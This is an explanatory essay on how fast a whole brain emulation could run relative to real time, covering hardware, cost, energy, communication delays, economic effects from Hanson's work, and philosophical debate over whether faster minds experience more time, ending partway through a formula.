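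Memory access may take longer than the updates in each step. After the deletions, the 20,000 chips hold roughly 100 trillion synapses. If neurons fire once a second on average, spikes reach about 500,000 of each chip's synapses in every step. The chip has to read each of these synapses' states and write it back, which moves 64 bytes per synapse by the memo's estimate, or 32 megabytes in total. At the H100's full memory speed of 3 terabytes a second, that takes 11 microseconds. But the synapses are scattered through the memory, and scattered access would reach only 10 to 30 per cent of full speed, according to one of the appendices. Each step would then take 36 to 107 microseconds, and k would be between about 1 and 3.

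The author uses these figures to estimate how many chips the machine needs, but not to calculate k. Based on these figures, k = 5 looks optimistic for this machine. The result depends heavily on how often neurons fire. At Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second for the human cortex, the memory traffic would take only 6 to 17 microseconds, and k = 5 would again be achievable. At 3 spikes per second, k would fall below 1.

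The assumption that all the chips must exchange messages every 0.1 milliseconds is probably too strict, since they could drift slightly out of step, as the circuit boards of Kauth and colleagues did. If no connection between two chips had a delay shorter than 1 millisecond, they could exchange messages once every ten steps. At k = 100, that would give each exchange 10 microseconds instead of 1, but it wouldn't reduce the number of updates or the traffic within each chip.

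No one has run anything like this machine. Lu and colleagues simulated a human-sized network with point neurons and fewer synapses, and each step took about 65 milliseconds of clock time. The memo's emulation would have to finish a step in 20 microseconds, some 3,000 times faster, and would need ten times as many steps per biological second. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Schons also estimates that a human brain would need 20,000 chips, but he assumes the simplest neuron model and newer chips than Lu and colleagues had. He expects that even these chips would spend most of their time moving data.

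### Checking the memo against its source

The memo takes its basic numbers from the data behind the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a project led by Schons. According to the report's website, by Zanichelli and colleagues, emulating a human brain in real time takes about 10¹⁹ operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. These figures agree with the memo's starting point of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and 2.7 petabytes, which doesn't yet include long-term learning.

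The report and the memo disagree about what today's computers can do. The report suggests that a cluster such as xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s and a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second, could run a human brain. That peak relies on tensor cores, circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers for AI models. The memo points out that scattered synapses don't come in such blocks. Without tensor cores, an H100 performs about 67 trillion operations a second at ordinary precision. Colossus would then reach 6.7 × 10¹⁸, about half of what constant updating would need.

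Based on the figures the memo quotes, event-driven updating of synapses can reduce the computing needed for the five-compartment model by a factor of about 50 at most, because neuron updates make up about 2 per cent of the work and continue at every step. The memo's central estimate of 25 is more believable than the report's claim of several orders of magnitude.

Neither of the report's scenarios includes long-term changes in synapses, so an emulation built to either one could not form new memories. Running it at high speed would have limited use because it would soon forget what it had worked out. The memo adds these changes, which roughly doubles the data needed per synapse.

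Estimates of how fast an emulated brain could run depend on a guess about how much biological detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap* gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on the level of detail. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy put 10¹⁵ near the middle of his estimates, but he was estimating the computing needed to match the brain's performance at tasks, with or without emulation. He also warned that computers would need enough memory and fast enough access to it.

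### Machines built for the purpose

The strongest reason to expect a larger k is that an emulation doesn't have to run on general-purpose chips. Neuromorphic chips avoid much of the data movement that slows the memo's machine, and one such system, BrainScaleS, already reaches k = 1,000, though with only 512 neurons.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* mentions Hala Point, a machine that Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. In its 2024 announcement, Intel said the machine could run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. That is a manufacturer's claim about simple neurons, and in the fruit fly model Intel's chips ran slower than real time when every neuron was busy. Matching the human brain would take 75 such machines by neuron count but more than 1,300 by synapse count.

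The patch of cortex that Kauth and colleagues ran at k = 20 shows the same problem of scale. It took 35 boards, and the human cortex has about 250,000 times as many neurons. At that ratio, the cortex alone would need nearly nine million boards, and they would have to exchange signals over much longer distances than the boards in the experiment did.

Signals in a brain take time to travel, which makes distance less of an obstacle for the machine emulating it. If two regions are 10 centimetres apart and signals travel between them at 5 metres per second, the biological delay is 20 milliseconds. At a speedup of k = 1,000, the machine has 20 microseconds to deliver the same message, long enough to send it across a large building. Between neighbouring patches, a delay of 1 millisecond leaves only 1 microsecond, so the chips that simulate them have to sit close together. A machine laid out like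 a brain, with short connections between neighbours and a few long ones, could meet both requirements.

The amount of traffic is harder to deal with. If engineers split a cube of simulated tissue into eight smaller cubes, each on its own chip, then each chip has an eighth of the neurons but a quarter of the original surface, so the number of signals crossing the surface per neuron roughly doubles. Beyond some point, adding chips mainly adds messages between them. Andregg (2023), in *How much compute is needed to run a human brain emulation*, thinks the computing needs may be smaller than people assume if a circuit-level model is enough, but he too considers connectivity a serious difficulty.

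Simpler models would help as much as better machines. The table above gives k a ceiling of 760 for point neurons on the memo's 20,000 chips, although memory traffic would keep it far lower. One could also run a detailed emulation slowly, record what it does, and train an ordinary neural network to copy it. The memo describes this as plausible for a few seconds of behaviour, but as doubtful over months, as memories and beliefs change. Such a copy would also be closer to a simulation than to an emulation.

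A speedup k in the tens or low hundreds therefore looks plausible for a purpose-built machine with fairly simple neurons, and the physics of signals doesn't rule out 1,000. A speedup of a million is much harder, because each 0.1-millisecond step would have to finish in 0.1 nanoseconds. In that time a signal on a circuit board travels 1.5 centimetres, and the fastest circuits Hanson mentions could switch fewer than 70 times in a row.

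### Cost, power and heat

The memo's machine needs 20,000 H100s to hold the synapses, even at k = 1. Cloud companies rent out H100s for about $2 an hour, so the machine costs about $40,000 an hour. Running at k = 5 requires no more chips, so an hour of emulated time costs only about $8,000. The cost per emulated hour falls as k rises, up to the highest speed the chips can manage.

Slowing an emulation down saves money only if computing costs more than memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that a slow emulation needs less computing than a fast one but about as much memory, so below some speed, slowing it further saves little. It cites Hanson's estimate that this threshold is between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed. In the memo's design, this threshold is above human speed. The difference may come partly from the kind of memory used, since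 a very slow emulation could store its synapses on cheap disks.

Once every chip is fully busy, going faster means adding chips. Hanson expects the cost to rise nearly in proportion to speed over a wide range, because a brain's neurons work in parallel and engineers can divide them among more processors. He calls the highest speed at which this holds the "top cheap" speed. If the neuron updates were the only work, a speedup of k = 1,000 would require about 2.3 million H100s, each handling about 38,000 neurons. They would cost about $4.6 million an hour, or $4,600 per emulated hour. Real H100s couldn't run the emulation this fast, because each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, and an H100 takes longer than that just to start a new piece of work.

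Power use also rises with speed. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw about 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The next table scales up both, generously assuming that the energy per emulated second stays the same.

| Speed-up factor | At a brain's efficiency | At an H100's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1,000 | 20 kilowatts | 1.6 gigawatts |
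| k = 1,000,000 | 20 megawatts | 1.6 terawatts |

A large nuclear reactor produces about 1.6 gigawatts, and 1.6 terawatts is nearly half of the world's average electricity supply. A million-fold speed-up would therefore need hardware far more efficient than today's.

Raising the clock rate of each chip is a poor alternative to adding more chips. A chip's power grows with its clock rate times the square of its voltage, and a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to clock rate, doubling the speed takes eight times the power and four times the energy per emulated second.

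Heat also limits how small the machine can be. Hanson's bound of a million or more applies to a machine the size of a brain, about 1.2 litres. Even if it were as efficient as a brain, that machine would release 20 megawatts at k = 1,000,000, well over a hundred times the heat per litre in the core of a typical power reactor. Spreading the parts out would make them easier to cool, but signals would have farther to go, so a machine ten times as wide would have a bound on k a tenth as high. Hanson acknowledges the heat problem when he says that a million-fold speed-up is feasible only if energy and cooling are cheap enough.

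### Biology before speed

No one yet has the data to put into such a machine. Researchers would have to map a brain's wiring and learn how its neurons and synapses behave, which wiring alone doesn't reveal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Scanning a whole brain would produce more than a zettabyte, a billion terabytes. Recording neural activity is further behind. Schons reports that even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover only about half of them, for a few minutes.

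It is also unclear what a model has to include. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a post that reprints the report's summary, lists direct electrical connections, supporting cells and chemicals that modulate neurons among the features that may matter. It recommends settling the question first in animals with fewer than a million neurons. Each necessary feature adds computation to every time step and lowers k.

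Schons thinks a well-tested emulation of a fruit fly or a young fish could arrive within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by 20 to 50 years. He thinks the first human emulation would probably be a composite of many people's data, without any one person's memories. Sandberg's median date for whole brain emulation is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*.

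Highly capable AI could bring these dates forward. By the memo's estimate, a human emulation would still take at least about a year even with AI that surpasses human researchers, because tissue has to be fixed, stained and imaged, and the method has to be tested on animals first. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts the whole process would speed up as much, since many stages depend on one another and on laboratory work.

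The memo's k of 5 is for chips that exist now, so an emulation's speed would depend on when it was built. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* finds that over the past two decades, peak computing speed has grown by a factor of 3 every two years, memory speed by 1.6, and the speed of links between chips by 1.4. If those trends lasted for another 22 years, until Schons's date for a human emulation, memory would be about 180 times faster and the links about 40 times faster. The same number of chips might then run the memo's model at a k in the tens or higher, provided that the delay of each message also shrank, which bandwidth figures don't measure.

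## When people and emulations run at different speeds

Suppose an emulation runs at k = 1,000, which is far beyond what the memo's 20,000 chips could support, though physics doesn't rule it out. If it asks a person a question and gets a reply 10 seconds later, it has waited 2.8 hours of emulated time. If the person sleeps on the question for eight hours, the wait is eleven months. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a paper on the effects of fast computing, notes that nothing would change if everything sped up equally. The consequences of a high k therefore come from the things that don't speed up with the emulation.

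### Talking to people

At 160 words a minute, a person takes six seconds to say a 16-word sentence. For the emulation, at k = 1,000, that is an hour and 40 minutes, and the sound would be too low to hear. People hear sounds that vibrate about 20 to 20,000 times a second. A sound that vibrates 20,000 times in a clock second vibrates only 20 times in an emulated second, so the highest note a person can hear would be the lowest the emulation could. Software would have to record the sentence and play it back a thousand times faster. The emulation could record an hour-long talk in 3.6 seconds of clock time, but a person who listened to all of it at normal speed would keep the emulation waiting nearly six weeks for a comment.

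A live conversation needs both sides to run at the same speed, and only the emulation can change its speed. If it slows to k = 1 for ten minutes, the conversation feels ordinary, but colleagues who stay at k = 1,000 get through almost a week of work in that time.

Supervising an emulation is harder than talking with it. If a manager reviewed its work once a week, 19 years would pass for the emulation between reviews. Sandberg warns that people can lose control of a process when it changes faster than they can follow. A manager could make the emulation wait for approval at every important step, but then the project would move at the manager's pace.

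### Thirty kilometres

Two emulations at k = 1,000 can talk to each other without changing speed, provided they are close together. Suppose that a round-trip delay of 0.2 seconds, about the time of a quick human reaction, is the most they can put up with. In clock time that is 0.2 milliseconds. Light travels 60 kilometres in 0.2 milliseconds, and the signal has to go there and back, so the two can be at most 30 kilometres apart. In general,

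greatest distance = signal speed × acceptable delay ÷ 2k

where the delay is in emulated time. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70 per cent of the speed of light, which shortens the distance further:

| Speed-up factor | At the speed of light | In optical fibre |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 30,000 km | 21,000 km |
| k = 1,000 | 30 km | 21 km |
| k = 1,000,000 | 30 m | 21 m |

At k = 1, an emulation could talk comfortably to anyone on Earth, because no two places are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) gives a distance of 15 kilometres for k = 1,000, which matches the formula's result for a delay of a tenth of a second at the speed of light.

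Contact is still possible beyond these distances, but it is slower. A round trip through fibre to the far side of the world takes about 0.19 seconds, or three minutes of emulated time at k = 1,000, which is too slow for conversation but fine for letters. At k = 1,000,000, the same round trip takes more than two days of emulated time.

The engineer Keith Henson thought that such delays would split emulations into small, separate cultures. *Henson On Ems*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, quotes Henson's reasoning ("em" is Hanson's word for an emulation). Henson assumed a million-fold speed-up and a delay of up to two seconds, which limits a community to 300 metres across. He imagined spheres of that size in the deep ocean, where water could cool them. Each could hold up to 28 million emulations in a single layer of 10-centimetre cubes, and would draw about 540 gigawatts, roughly a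 sixth of the world's average electricity supply. A tenfold increase in speed would make the sphere a tenth as wide, with room for only a hundredth as many emulations.

Hanson rejects both of Henson's main assumptions. Henson expected emulations to run as fast as possible because quick wits are sexually attractive, but emulations would reproduce by copying, and running a million times faster should cost about a million times more. Henson also assumed that the range of easy conversation determines how far a culture extends, but people shared cultures when letters took weeks to arrive, and they still have many cultures now that nearly anyone can telephone anyone else. City size has depended more on how far people can commute in an hour. The 30-kilometre limit therefore applies to live meetings, and emulations could belong to much larger organisations whose members write to each other.

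### Small bodies and virtual rooms

An ordinary human body would feel maddeningly slow to an emulation running at k = 1,000. Reaching for a cup takes about 0.3 seconds, which is five minutes of emulated time. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that the small moving parts of the human body naturally swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and that human reaction times are about as long. A brain with much faster reactions would help occasionally, but too rarely to be worthwhile. According to Sandberg, the response time of many physical systems is proportional to their size, so a body a thousandth as tall as a person, or less than two millimetres high, could keep up with a mind running a thousand times faster.

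Hanson adds that gravity would seem weaker in such a body and winds stronger. An object dropped from 1.7 metres hits the ground in about 0.6 seconds, while one dropped from 1.7 millimetres takes about 0.019 seconds, or 19 seconds of emulated time at k = 1,000. The world would also look dim, because only a thousandth as much light would reach the eye in each emulated second. Sandberg explains that a sensor sampling this quickly picks up mostly noise unless the signal is strong. The emulation would need far brighter lighting or much more sensitive eyes to see as well as a person does in an ordinary room.

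Software can set a virtual room's gravity and brightness to any value and run the room at the same k as its occupants. Hanson expects most emulations to work and relax in virtual surroundings, partly for this reason. Computing the room costs money, but scenery needs much less computation than a mind. Minor characters who could hold an intelligent conversation would usually be too expensive.

### Why speeds would cluster

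If running costs rise in proportion to speed, as Hanson expects, an hour of emulated work costs the same at k = 10 as at k = 10,000, so cost is no reason to prefer either speed. He therefore considers what different speeds would be useful for.

Emulations that often talk to each other would want to run at the same speed. If one runs at k = 8,000 and the other at k = 1,000, a remark that takes the slower one a minute to make lasts eight minutes for the faster one. The slower one could move to faster hardware for the meeting, but switching is inconvenient. Hanson expects most emulations to settle on a few standard speeds, each about eight times as fast as the one below it.

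The faster a group runs, the closer together its members have to be, so fast emulations would pay more for sites in the middle of a city, while slower ones could live at the edge and still talk to everyone. Hanson thinks the very fastest might often end up on the outskirts too. In a short paper in Angle Journal (2015), he argues that emulated cities could outgrow human ones because congested commuting would no longer hold them back. Virtual meetings wouldn't speed up deliveries, though. At k = 1,000, a van's half-hour trip across 30 kilometres of city would take three weeks of emulated time, so a workshop running at that speed would be better off with suppliers next door.

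Speed is especially useful when tasks depend closely on each other. An organisation could give two related tasks to two emulations who confer, or give both to one emulation running twice as fast. The single worker may be less skilled at one of the tasks and loses time switching between them, but doesn't have to explain anything to a partner. Hanson thinks this could favour using one very fast author to write a large piece of software, or one very fast boss in place of a thousand managers. A boss running a thousand times faster than the staff could give each of a thousand subordinates an hour of full attention for every hour they worked. Speed would also help in negotiations, since the faster party has longer to think between offers.

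Fast emulations would probably also be richer and have higher status. Counting votes would become awkward, because an owner could use the same hardware to run one emulation at k = 1,000 or a thousand copies at k = 1. Hanson thinks giving each emulation one vote would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring of speeds.

In *Variations*, a later chapter of the book, he puts the typical speed within a factor of four of k = 1,000. By the distance formula, emulations could then hold live meetings across 120 kilometres at the slow end of that range and 7.5 kilometres at the fast end, roughly the sizes of cities. He expects the typical speed to decline slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them. His estimate is a guess that depends on other guesses about a competitive economy full of cheap copies. The prediction that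 emulations will cluster is more secure, since it assumes only that they need to talk and dislike waiting.

### A thousand years in a working day

Bostrom described what a fast mind could do in a passage of *Superintelligence* that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes in full. At k = 10,000, an emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At k = 1,000,000, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since eight hours at k = 1,000,000 is a little over 900 years. (His other example, a teacup that takes several hours to fall to the carpet at k = 10,000, is exaggerated. A drop of one metre would last about 75 minutes.)

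His examples of work involve reading, writing and thinking, which an emulation could do at full speed if it already had everything it needed. But an emulation writing a thesis on how fast oak trees grow would have to wait for the trees to grow. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, reports a similar objection from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks faster thought couldn't speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back.

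A formula from computing shows how much difference the slow parts make. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a task helps only as far as that part takes up the time. If the original project takes 1 unit of time, and a share p of it runs k times faster while the rest stays the same, then

total time = (1 − p) + p/k

If a project lasts ten months and three of them are spent waiting for deliveries, test results and other people's decisions, p is 0.7. At k = 1,000 the project takes 0.3007 of its original time, so it runs about 3.3 times as fast. The seven months of thought shrink to about five hours, but the three months of waiting stay the same. Raising k to a million would save only about five more hours.

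| Share of time spent waiting | Gain at k = 5 | Gain at k = 1,000 | Gain at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 10% | 3.6 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 4.8 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 5.0 times | 500 times | 999 times |

To get even half the benefit of k = 1,000, a year-long project could include no more than about nine hours of waiting. Very few projects that involve customers, patients or building work have so little waiting, though mathematics and some programming might.

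Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of waiting, however, and a fast mind could try to reduce it. It could replace some experiments with calculations, or order ten tests together instead of choosing each one after seeing the last result. If better planning halved the three months of waiting, the gain at k = 1,000 would double to about 6.6 times. Sandberg similarly notes that people often get round theoretical limits on algorithms by restating the problem or accepting an approximate answer. The law also concerns latency, the time until one project is finished. Throughput, the number of projects finished in a year, can rise much more, because an emulation can work on a hundred other projects while it waits for the first.

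Institutions add a different kind of delay. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with the people in them. A shop assistant can stop a thief in seconds, but the shop may have taken months or years to work out what its assistants should do. A company made up entirely of emulations at k = 1,000 could presumably revise its procedures a thousand times faster, but a human court or electorate couldn't. Human readers would also limit the benefit of a thousand years of scientific papers. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter argued that scientists already publish far more than their colleagues can read or recognise. Others attributed slow progress to the easy discoveries having been made first, and one of them admitted that the evidence on all sides was mostly anecdotal.

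Hanson expects an emulation economy to double in size every few weeks, mostly because factories could make new workers as quickly as they make new machines. He thinks the speed of the emulations would matter less because, on his assumptions, one worker at k = 1,000 costs as much as a thousand workers at k = 1 and works the same total number of hours.

Speed does provide an earlier result, and sometimes a result is useful only if it comes early. Sandberg gives the example of Japan's earthquake warning system, which stops trains before the shaking reaches them. The same calculation finished a minute later would be just as accurate but useless. He also cautions that fast decisions may be based on little data. At k = 1,000, an emulation that thinks about a problem for a full subjective day sees only 86 seconds of new events in that time.

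### A year in a sealed room

The essayist Gwern examined the value of extra time in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, using a device from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people enter a chamber whose door opens once a day. By the time it opens again, they have lived through a year, so for them k is 365. Nothing, including messages, can go in or out during that year.

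Gwern concludes that hardly anyone would have a use for the chamber. Its occupants still age a year for each year inside, so they save no time and only use up their lives sooner by the calendar. Someone could come out after a few weeks with a dozen doctorates, but would have spent the best years of a life in what amounts to a prison. Studying outside for the same number of years would have been cheaper and more pleasant. A dead hard drive or a forgotten component could stop work until the door opened. Researchers with no one to criticise them can follow a mistake for months, and taking a group along doesn't solve this, because groups talk themselves into mistakes too.

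Amdahl's law also limits the benefit, because work outside the chamber would not speed up. A team of phone programmers could return after a day with a year's worth of improvements, but other people would still have to test them and send them to customers. The chamber would mainly be useful in races, such as when a hedge fund wants a year's research before its rivals can react, and for a few unusual tasks like ageing wine. Gwern thinks a world with such chambers would look much like ours.

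Gwern gives four reasons why an emulation running at k = 365 would do better than a person in a similar position. It can communicate with the outside world, and when a reply is slow it can switch to other work or reduce its speed. It can use the world's power stations and chip factories, so it doesn't have to bring a year's supplies. It also has outside resources and ways of improving itself that a person lacks. Finally, its body doesn't age, so it could earn a dozen doctorates without losing its youth.

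Communication makes the biggest difference to research because it brings in missing facts and outside criticism, but it would still be slow. A web page that loads in one second would take six minutes of emulated time at k = 365 and 17 minutes at k = 1,000. A lone emulation with only human critics would wait weeks or years of emulated time for their comments, which is not so different from being in the chamber. An emulation living among others at its own speed could discuss its work with them without that delay. Gwern's case for emulations is therefore much stronger for a community than for a single fast mind, though none of the four reasons would speed up outside processes such as the growth of an oak tree.

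### Growing old, slowing down and pausing

Hanson doubts that emulations would escape ageing entirely. He thinks minds, like other complex adaptive systems, become less flexible the longer they adapt to particular conditions. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, he put an emulation's useful career at perhaps a century of emulated time, while the summary of his book says it could last a few centuries. At k = 1,000, an emulated century takes 36.5 clock days. A faster emulation would therefore grow old sooner by the calendar, as *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, points out. No one has observed a mind with 200 years of experience, so the length of such a career is speculation.

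An emulation that can no longer earn its keep could retire by slowing down. Its running cost has two parts:

cost per clock hour = M + C × k

Running an emulation at k times human speed costs M + Ck per unit of time, where M is the cost of storing the state of its brain and C is the cost of the computing it needs at human speed. The two parts are equal at k = M/C, which Hanson calls the base speed. Halving an emulation's speed reduces its running cost by 45 per cent if it starts at ten times the base speed, but by less than 5 per cent if it starts at a tenth of the base speed.

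AI Impacts calculates a middle estimate for the base speed of one ten-billionth of human speed. At this rate, an emulation would experience about three seconds in a thousand years. If it had been running since the universe began, it would have experienced a little over a year. AI Impacts gives a thousand years for a mind at its highest estimate, a millionth of human speed, but a millionth of 13.8 billion years is nearly 14,000 years. Hanson takes some confidence from the ratio between the two costs, which has hardly changed in four decades, although the memo's design puts the base speed above human speed.

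Well above the base speed, slowing down doesn't make each year an emulation experiences any cheaper. But a retired emulation that runs slowly spreads its spending over more calendar time, so its savings can earn more interest. If it runs slowly enough, the interest alone might cover its running costs.

More calendar time also leaves more time for wars and bankruptcies. Hanson suggests that the era of emulations might last only a year or two, and an emulation running at a millionth of human speed would experience two years as about a minute. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he compares slow retirees to ghosts, because faster emulations could talk to them with some trouble but would usually ignore them. An emulation whose investments failed could keep slowing down a great deal before it reached the base speed. After that, the only way left to save money would be to erase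 it.

Pausing sets k to zero, so no emulated time passes and only the cost of storage remains. An emulation at k = 1,000 might need to pause during the ten-month project, because the three months of waiting would last about 250 emulated years, longer than the whole career Hanson described in the interview. If it had no other work to do, it could pause until the results came in and be no older when it read them. Colleagues who kept running at k = 1,000 would by then have gained about 250 years of experience or retired.

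## Whether a faster mind lives through more time

Suppose an emulation running at k = 1,000 is in pain for one minute of clock time. In that minute the computer simulates 1,000 minutes of brain activity, or nearly 17 hours. If the emulation is conscious, which nobody could currently confirm, has it suffered for a minute or for most of a day? The answer affects how urgent it is to help, and the same question arises for pleasure.

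In 2014, Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the principle of the subjective rate of time, which holds that wherever the length of an experience matters for its own sake, its subjective length is what counts. They stated the principle without arguing for it. Subjective length, as they used the term, depends on the speed of the program, so it corresponds to emulated time, and on their principle the emulation suffers for 17 hours. They distinguished this from a person's impression of how fast time is passing. Cocaine may make a person feel that more time has passed than has, but it probably changes the speed of the brain's basic computations very little.

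Carl Shulman and Bostrom relied on the same idea in 2021, when they argued that digital minds could have a superhuman capacity for welfare and might one day account for most of the wellbeing in the world. Speed was one of several reasons they gave. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who discusses their argument in *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), thinks that no one has yet given a good reason to measure pain in subjective time.

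### Seeming longer without running faster

Felt duration differs from judged duration, which is psychologists' term for a belief about how much time has passed. Mogensen imagines someone who has six minutes of pain but always believes it lasted five. Her mistake makes her no better off. In experiments with sounds of up to about half a minute, people's reports of whether time was dragging or flying were unrelated to their estimates of the sounds' length. In a 2023 working paper, an earlier version of the same argument, Mogensen also says that people with depression tend to feel time passing slowly, but their estimates of duration don't differ significantly from other people's.

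People in car crashes and earthquakes often say that everything went into slow motion. In 2007 Chess Stetson, Matthew Fiesta and David Eagleman tested whether frightened people see faster. They dropped volunteers 31 metres into a net, a fall of about two and a half seconds. Each volunteer wore a wrist display that alternated between a number and its negative image, slightly too fast to read under normal conditions. If fear sped up vision, the volunteers should have been able to read the number as they fell.

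The volunteers judged their own fall to have lasted 36 per cent longer than falls they had watched, but they read the display no better while falling than they had on the ground. According to Mogensen, the researchers had expected the opposite. People can therefore judge their own fall to be 36 per cent longer than someone else's without their brains running at k = 1.36. The volunteers gave their estimates after landing, so the experiment doesn't show what the fall felt like as it happened. A rich memory of a frightening event may have lengthened their estimates.

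A mind can also run a thousand times faster without feeling that time has slowed. An emulation at k = 1,000, living in a virtual room that runs at the same speed, would see cups fall and hear friends talk at an ordinary pace, so it would report that time was passing normally. Whether a mind feels that time has slowed is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it is running faster.

### Flickering lights

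Research on animals has relied on a more measurable quantity, the critical flicker-fusion frequency, which is the rate at which a flickering lamp begins to look steady. In humans it is about 60 flickers a second. Mogensen gives 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. A flycatcher can follow a darting fly that a person sees only as a blur.

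Jason Schukraft, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thought this might matter for welfare, because animals that experience more in each second would also suffer more in each second of pain. In *The Subjective Experience of Time*, he concluded that songbirds and honey bees probably suffer more per second of clock time than comparable animals with slower experience. He put the chance that species differ in their experience of time at about 70 per cent.

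He was less confident that flicker could measure the difference. Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* collects thresholds for more than 70 species, ranging from about 7 to 200 flickers a second, and puts the chance that they roughly track subjective time at 40 per cent, even under ideal conditions. A person's threshold falls in dim light, for example, but time doesn't seem to pass at a different speed. The measure also covers only vision, so it is a poor guide to the experience of a bat that hunts by sound. And an insect could use fast vision to trigger a hard-wired reflex without having any more conscious moments. Schukraft contrasts the tsetse fly, whose behaviour is probably rigid, with the ground squirrel, which has to decide whether a predator has seen it and which alarm call to give.

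The measured threshold also depends on the method. Some researchers train animals to choose between a flickering window and a steady one, while others record the retina's electrical response, which often gives a higher value. The retina may respond to flicker that the animal does not see. Haarlem, whose thesis measured flicker fusion in healthy people, found that thresholds differ substantially between people but stay stable within each person. If the flicker threshold set the pace of experience, some people would permanently live through more time in a day than others, but flicker tests alone are weak evidence for such a large claim.

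Rethink Priorities warns against dividing 146 by 60 and counting each minute of a flycatcher's pain as 2.4 human minutes, because even if flicker did track subjective time, the relation might not be proportional. Schukraft calls the field speculative. Only a handful of studies have tried to measure differences in subjective time directly, all of them in humans.

A whole-brain speed-up avoids most of these difficulties. A flycatcher's vision may be fast while its other processes are not, but at k = 1,000 every modelled process speeds up by the same factor. The moral question of whether the speed matters remains.

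Schukraft argued for counting felt time instead of clock time by comparing duration with intensity. Two people may receive the same electric shock and feel different amounts of pain, and the pain matters, not the voltage. Mogensen has answered that this comparison supports counting how long a sensation lasts rather than how long its cause lasts. If someone touches a hot stove for a second and the burn hurts for ten minutes, the ten minutes matter, but a clock can measure them.

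### Two theories of felt duration

Mogensen begins his own argument by noting that hardly anyone can say what felt duration is. He therefore takes two theories he finds plausible and asks whether what each describes would make a pain worse.

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips hold that time seems to slow down when a person's thoughts speed up relative to outside events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. Most survivors interviewed in a 1977 study of such emergencies said their thoughts had raced. The theory fits the free-fall experiment, since faster thinking needn't make vision sharper. Arstila thinks people in an emergency feel they have longer to examine each snapshot of the scene, rather than seeing more snapshots.

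Mogensen says that if this is what felt duration is, then felt duration makes no difference to how bad a pain is. If someone has a toothache while their thoughts move quickly compared with the traffic outside, the tooth hurts just as much for just as long. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense by drawing attention to it or causing panic, but the added harm would then come from the intensity.

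One could object that people are equally unmoved by a description of pain as nerve cells firing, yet nobody concludes that pain is unimportant. Mogensen replies that whether pain is just nerve cells firing is controversial. The theory of racing thoughts, by contrast, describes felt duration in terms of experience, so people are in a good position to judge whether they care about it.

The argument works better for car crashes than for emulations. In the virtual room described above, thoughts and events keep their usual relative speeds, so by this theory nothing feels slow. If the same emulation is connected to a camera in an ordinary room, everything seems slow. The computed brain activity could include the same toothache in both cases. The mismatch that Arstila and Phillips describe can't be what the emulation has more of at k = 1,000, because it disappears when the surroundings speed up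 too. Showing that the mismatch is unimportant therefore leaves open whether 17 hours of brain activity contain 17 hours of pain.

The other theory goes back to the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer, who suggested in 1864 that experience comes in separate frames, like a film. The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme has developed a modern version, in which an event feels longer when a person's experience of it contains more frames. Some experiments suggest that experience does come in frames. People can see a spinning disc appear to turn backwards under constant light, as wheels do in films. In a study by Michael Herzog and colleagues, two small shifts of a line in opposite directions cancelled out if they came close enough together. When shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, the first two cancelled but the third did not, although it was closer in time to the second than the first was. One possible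 explanation is that the brain gathers information in successive windows of about 450 milliseconds. However, a review by the psychologist Peter White found the evidence for frames weak.

If a pain is worse when it is divided into more frames, Mogensen argues, the reason can't simply be that each frame is one unit of pain, because a mind without frames seems possible. If such a mind had one unbroken experience from one period of unconsciousness to the next, counting experiences would make eight hours of agony no worse than a second of it.

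He considers two better explanations. The first is that more frames might reveal peaks of pain that fewer frames would average out. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity. A pain that alternates between 8 and 2 then scores 64 + 4 = 68 over two moments, while a steady 5 scores 25 + 25 = 50. But a pain that never varies has no peaks to reveal, so extra frames wouldn't make it worse.

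Alternatively, there might be gaps between frames in which a person feels nothing. If a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap y milliseconds, squeezing out the gaps would fill more of each minute with pain, up to a limit of

1 + y/x

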